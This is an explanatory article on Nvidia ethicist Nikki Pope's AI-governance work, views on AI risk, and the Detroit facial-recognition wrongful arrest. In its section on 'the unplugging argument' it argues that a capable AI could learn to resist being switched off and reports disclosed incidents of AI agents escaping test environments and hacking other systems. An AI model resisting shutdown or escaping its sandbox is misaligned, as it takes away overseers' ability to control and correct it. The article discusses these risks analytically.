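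By October 2025, when Nvidia updated its post, it had released free templates that other companies could use to document datasets, containers (packages that bundle a model with the software it needs) and complete systems. It was also revising its cards to keep up with regulations such as the EU AI Act. In its reporting for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that more than 1,000 of its models now meet the Model Card++ standard. That figure measures documentation, and a well-documented model can still be biased or unsafe.

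### Scoring the risk of new models

Pope co-wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* with three other people. It sets out how Nvidia decides how closely to check a model, but does not identify who wrote which part. A team first rates the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes its risk level. Software that identifies objects in a shop might be level 1. The same software would be level 3 in a hospital, and level 5 if it could act without a user's approval.

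| Risk level | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | Detailed risk assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | Detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as the AI Ethics Committee |

Restricting a model's use can lower its level, but adding safeguards does not. A team can move a level 5 model to level 4 by testing it under defined conditions and then technically preventing its use outside them. The restriction is sensible because it limits what can go wrong, but it also moves the decision from a committee to the head of a business unit, who may have a commercial interest in the release. Military uses start at level 4, so they do not automatically go to the committee. The committee is only partly independent, because its members are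 Nvidia employees.

The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for harms that last longer, start faster or are harder to detect or predict. In the paper's example, the risk that a model will spread disinformation falls from 49 to 5 once the team blocks toxic prompts, limits how often people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output. The 49 must be illustrative, because no combination of the published values produces it, and the nearest possible score is 48.

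A more serious weakness is that the formula has no term for how many people a hazard harms or how badly. Duration captures some of this, since a permanent injury scores higher than a brief one, and the first rating partly reflects the stakes in each industry. But a permanent inconvenience and a death could receive the same score. In Pope's own research subject, for example, a wrong risk score might put one defendant in jail for a night and cause another to lose a job or a home. The published list of uses, which is not exhaustive, does not mention courts.

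Simkin and colleagues also list four large-scale dangers from the most capable models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and discrimination "at scale". Discrimination is the closest of these to Pope's earlier work. Nvidia says it is not developing any frontier models, but it defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. A model that only matched them would not count, although its broad capabilities could still place it at level 5.

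### Automating the paperwork

By October 2025, when it updated its Model Card++ post, Nvidia had a tool that drafts model cards automatically. In 2026 the company explained in a separate post how the tool works and published test results. That post, co-written by Pratyusha Maiti, a software engineer on Trustworthy AI products, does not mention Pope. *Detecting Documentation Gaps Before AI Model Release?* (Morishige, 2026) reports that the tool was still in early access at the end of May.

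A developer gives the tool a web address or uploads a model's files. The tool sorts the material into documentation, settings and code, and a language model finds the relevant passages and fills in the card. The developer can correct the draft before publishing it. In Nvidia's tests this took between 52 and 86 seconds per model.

Nvidia reported that the tool filled in 91% of fields and that 76% of its answers were correct. When the testers removed all written documentation and left only the code, it filled in 61% of fields and accuracy fell to 28%, although Nvidia calculated the second accuracy figure more strictly. About a quarter of the tool's answers were wrong even with the documentation available, although the company says that it reports missing information instead of guessing.

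Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese technology firm Classmethod, suggests using the tool to find gaps before a release. This seems better than letting it write the final card, because people may not notice a plausible mistake, but a blank field prompts them to look for the answer. If a team never tested its model for bias, a tool that reads the team's files can at best report that the test is missing.

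## What has she argued about the risks of AI?

Pope's public views on AI risk are known mainly from two interviews. Techopedia's *The Big Interview With Nikki Pope* appears to date from early 2024, and she spoke to Tech'ed Up later that year. No known interview with her on the subject dates from 2025 or 2026, so her views may have changed since then.

In her central argument, Pope uses the phrase "existential threat" for harm that AI does to particular people now. In debates about AI, the phrase usually means a danger to humanity's survival, such as people losing control of a very capable system. Her examples include a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, a single mother who cannot get fair treatment from a mortgage lender's software, and Black kidney patients who receive worse care than white ones. She also told Techopedia that communities face an existential threat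 if they cannot share in AI's benefits.

Of these examples, only the arrest is a specific event. Pope said the mortgage software would "maybe" be unfair, and she did not name a medical system. But the kidney example has a real precedent in formulas much simpler than AI. For years, standard US formulas for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a higher score than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Kidney specialists recommended dropping the race adjustment in 2021.

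### The Detroit arrest

Pope told Tech'ed Up that Detroit police had arrested a man in front of his wife and children because of facial recognition. She said he later had stress problems and a heart attack, and lost his job. She did not name him, but the arrest matches that of Robert Williams. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, describes his arrest on its case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match.

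In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security footage was dim, and the thief wore a hat and never looked straight at the camera. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the software matched a still from the footage to Williams's expired driving licence, but not to his current one. A detective then arranged a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's. A security consultant who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the footage picked him out. The detective left this out of his request for a warrant.

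On 9 January 2020 police handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his daughters, aged five and two. They held him for about 30 hours. When investigators showed him the picture of the thief, he held it up beside his own face, and they appeared to realise their mistake. They released him about eight hours later, with the charge still pending. The city denied his allegations in court, but its police chief apologised and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", according to WIRED's *How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives* (2022).

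Pope's account of what happened next fits Williams less well. She seems to have combined his story with that of Michael Oliver, whom the same detective had investigated over a snatched phone. The details of Oliver's arrest come from *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021), filed by his lawyers, Robinson and Associates.

| Pope's account | Robert Williams | Michael Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in front of his wife and children | Yes | No, at a traffic stop on his way to work |
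| Stress | Post-traumatic stress disorder and panic attacks | Serious emotional distress |
| Heart attack | Several strokes, but no reported heart attack | None reported |
| Lost his job | Feared losing it, but no reported loss | Yes, a job painting car parts |

Williams told WIRED he did not know whether his strokes were related to stress from the case or to the deaths of two siblings. Pope's errors make one case sound worse than it was, but her broader point still holds. Oliver said "everything went down the drain" when he lost his job, and it took him about a year to recover.

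The software's share of the blame is less clear. Detroit's reports to detectives stated, in capital letters, that a match was only a lead and not a positive identification. But a bad match puts an innocent person who resembles the culprit into a line-up, where a witness is more likely to make the kind of mistake that concerned Pope in her work with exonerees. Federal tests cited in Williams's complaint found that false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces, with rates up to 100 times higher for some countries than for others.

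In September 2019 Detroit limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out a search over stolen watches. But the city did not recheck its earlier matches, so police arrested Williams four months later because of an old one. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Under the settlement, police may not arrest anyone or hold a line-up solely because of a match, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. The city also had to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. In 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the audit was complete, but could not immediately summarise its findings.

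### Present harms and the unplugging argument

Pope wants regulators to deal with cases like these before worrying about humanity in "10, 15, 20, 50 years". The victims are identifiable, the harm has already happened, and Detroit's new rules are one practical remedy.

The main objection is that priorities should depend on how bad a harm could be as well as how certain it is. A small chance of a global catastrophe might justify starting on precautions now, especially if those precautions take years to develop. Using "existential" for both a family's ruin and human extinction makes the two harder to compare. Governments can work on both kinds of harm, and some measures, such as testing systems before release, help with both.

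Pope also told Tech'ed Up that she never understands how AI could threaten humanity "if all you have to do is unplug the computer". Her case for putting present harms first does not depend on this claim, because someone who thinks losing control of AI is a real possibility could still want the government to stop wrongful arrests first.

The unplugging argument is much weaker. Switching a system off works only if someone notices the problem in time, controls every computer it runs on and is willing to accept the consequences. Thousands of people may have copies of a model that anyone can download, and a hospital that relies on a system may hesitate to turn it off. An AI system also doesn't need to be conscious or afraid of death to resist. It can't finish its task if it is switched off, so a capable enough system might learn to prevent that.

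In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. The incidents were far from a threat to humanity, but they made it harder to assume that a system will stay where its developers put it. Unplugging one computer does little good if the agent has already reached another.

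Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shares Pope's scepticism. He called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" in December 2025, according to Ticong's *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (2025). Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he warned policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, because an overreaction could slow the adoption of AI. Pope and Huang both work for a company that makes money from that adoption, and so benefits if people worry less about losing control of AI. But Pope's argument gives regulators more to do about the AI already in use, which does not obviously help Nvidia.

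### Toasters and hallucinations

Pope thinks people fear AI partly because they talk about it as if it were a person. She told Tech'ed Up that a chatbot finds patterns and predicts the next word of a response, and does not think or converse. She compares it to a toaster, which you turn down if it burns the toast.

She particularly dislikes "hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. She says that humans hallucinate, whereas language models create incorrect information. The word is also technically misleading, because it suggests a fault that interrupts normal operation, when a model produces true and false sentences by the same process. Human terms can also make a company's product sound responsible for its own errors.

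Words that describe AI as if it were a person are hard to avoid, though. Pope herself told Techopedia that a chatbot had "wrongly accused" a law professor. Huang has said that AI is "no longer hallucinating", a claim that The Decoder, a technology news site, disputes. In Pope's terms, he claimed that AI no longer produces incorrect information, which is false.

She illustrated how much a model depends on its training data with an early image generator, which produced four middle-aged white men when she asked for an "American company CEO". Adding "diverse" gave her a wider range of hair colours. She eventually got one Asian man, but never a woman or a Black person. She said results are much better now because developers have made their data more representative or added guardrails afterwards. Developers can therefore adjust a model, as her toaster comparison suggests, but they have no single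 dial, and fixing one behaviour can change another.

Her description of word prediction is accurate but incomplete. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. But developers also train models to produce answers that people rate highly or that a computer can verify, so models trained this way do more than imitate existing text.

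AI results since 2024 show how much this process can achieve. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. The models could not simply have copied the answers, because the problems are new each year. Even if a model only predicts words, we can't infer much from that about which problems it can solve.

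Such results do not show that a model is conscious, and Pope may well be right that it is not. But a system could be dangerous without being sentient, because the risk of losing control depends on what the system can do.

### Old laws and new tests

Pope told Techopedia that AI is a product, so existing laws on intellectual property, product liability and privacy apply to it. A self-driving car has to meet the safety rules for cars, and may need extra ones for detecting cyclists and pedestrians. Employers that use AI in recruitment must watch for discrimination. She noted that Amazon stopped using a tool for reviewing CVs in 2018 because it was biased against women.

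Williams's case supports her. He sued under a federal civil rights law from 1871 and a Michigan anti-discrimination law, neither of which was written for AI. But existing law may offer a remedy without preventing the harm. Williams settled more than four years after his arrest, and he had the ACLU's lawyers.

Pope considers defamation less settled. In April 2023 a chatbot falsely described a law professor committing a sexual assault on a trip he had never taken, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. She asked whether the company that deployed the chatbot or the person who typed the prompt would be liable if he sued. She did not mention the developer of the underlying model, which may be a different company. That possibility matters to Nvidia, which builds models for its customers.

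A Georgia court decided a similar case in May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Pope's question therefore remains open when a reader believes a false claim and repeats it.

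She also wants the amount of testing to depend on the risk. Software that recommends medical procedures needs stronger checks than software that recommends films. Nvidia applies the same principle in its own risk levels. The tests she suggests include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A certification scheme could then show customers that a product meets minimum standards.

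The EU's AI Act also sets stricter rules for riskier uses. European lawmakers evidently did not think older laws were enough. The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, a few days before Pope joined the Nvidia ethics panel that Futurum Group reviewed. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

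Certification might not have helped Williams. The federal tests of facial recognition used high-quality photographs, while Detroit police used a dim image of a man in a hat. A certificate would need to state the conditions under which a system works, and someone would have to make sure users kept to them.

### Communities that build their own AI

Pope calls language a "passion project". There are about 7,000 languages, but AI developers have concentrated on a few, above all English. She gives the example of a pregnant woman who speaks Swahili and needs medical help from a system that does not understand her. Pope argues that translating an English system with a dictionary would not solve the problem, because it would miss slang and local expressions that could affect the diagnosis.

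She thinks communities should build their own tools, because it is "presumptuous" for a technology company to assume it knows what they need. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that developed its own speech recognition. It already had the community's trust, and it secured the support of elders before collecting data. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded about 310 hours of speech for it in ten days, mostly by reading set phrases aloud. Te Hiku used recordings paired with their text to train a model that transcribes Māori. It now licenses the model to other organisations, and the revenue goes back to the community.

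Nvidia, whose chips and software Te Hiku used, says the models transcribe Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. If those figures count words, about one word in twelve is wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. That accuracy is good enough to make a radio archive searchable but would be risky in Pope's medical example. Speakers of many smaller languages would also struggle to find 2,500 volunteers or a trusted broadcaster to organise them. Pope acknowledges that building AI is expensive and could widen the gap between communities.

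Her own team has worked on American Sign Language (ASL). Nvidia built Signs, a website for learning the language, with the American Society for Deaf Children and the creative agency Hello Monday, according to Boone in *It's a Sign*. Pope also co-wrote, with 22 others, a 2026 paper behind Nvidia's *ASL 1000*, a collection of videos for training AI to recognise and translate signs. Software marked the position of the hands, face and body in each video, and people then corrected the results. The project addresses the shortage of data that she described, but the Deaf community has less control over this data than Te Hiku has over its own, because Nvidia manages the collection and sets its licence terms.
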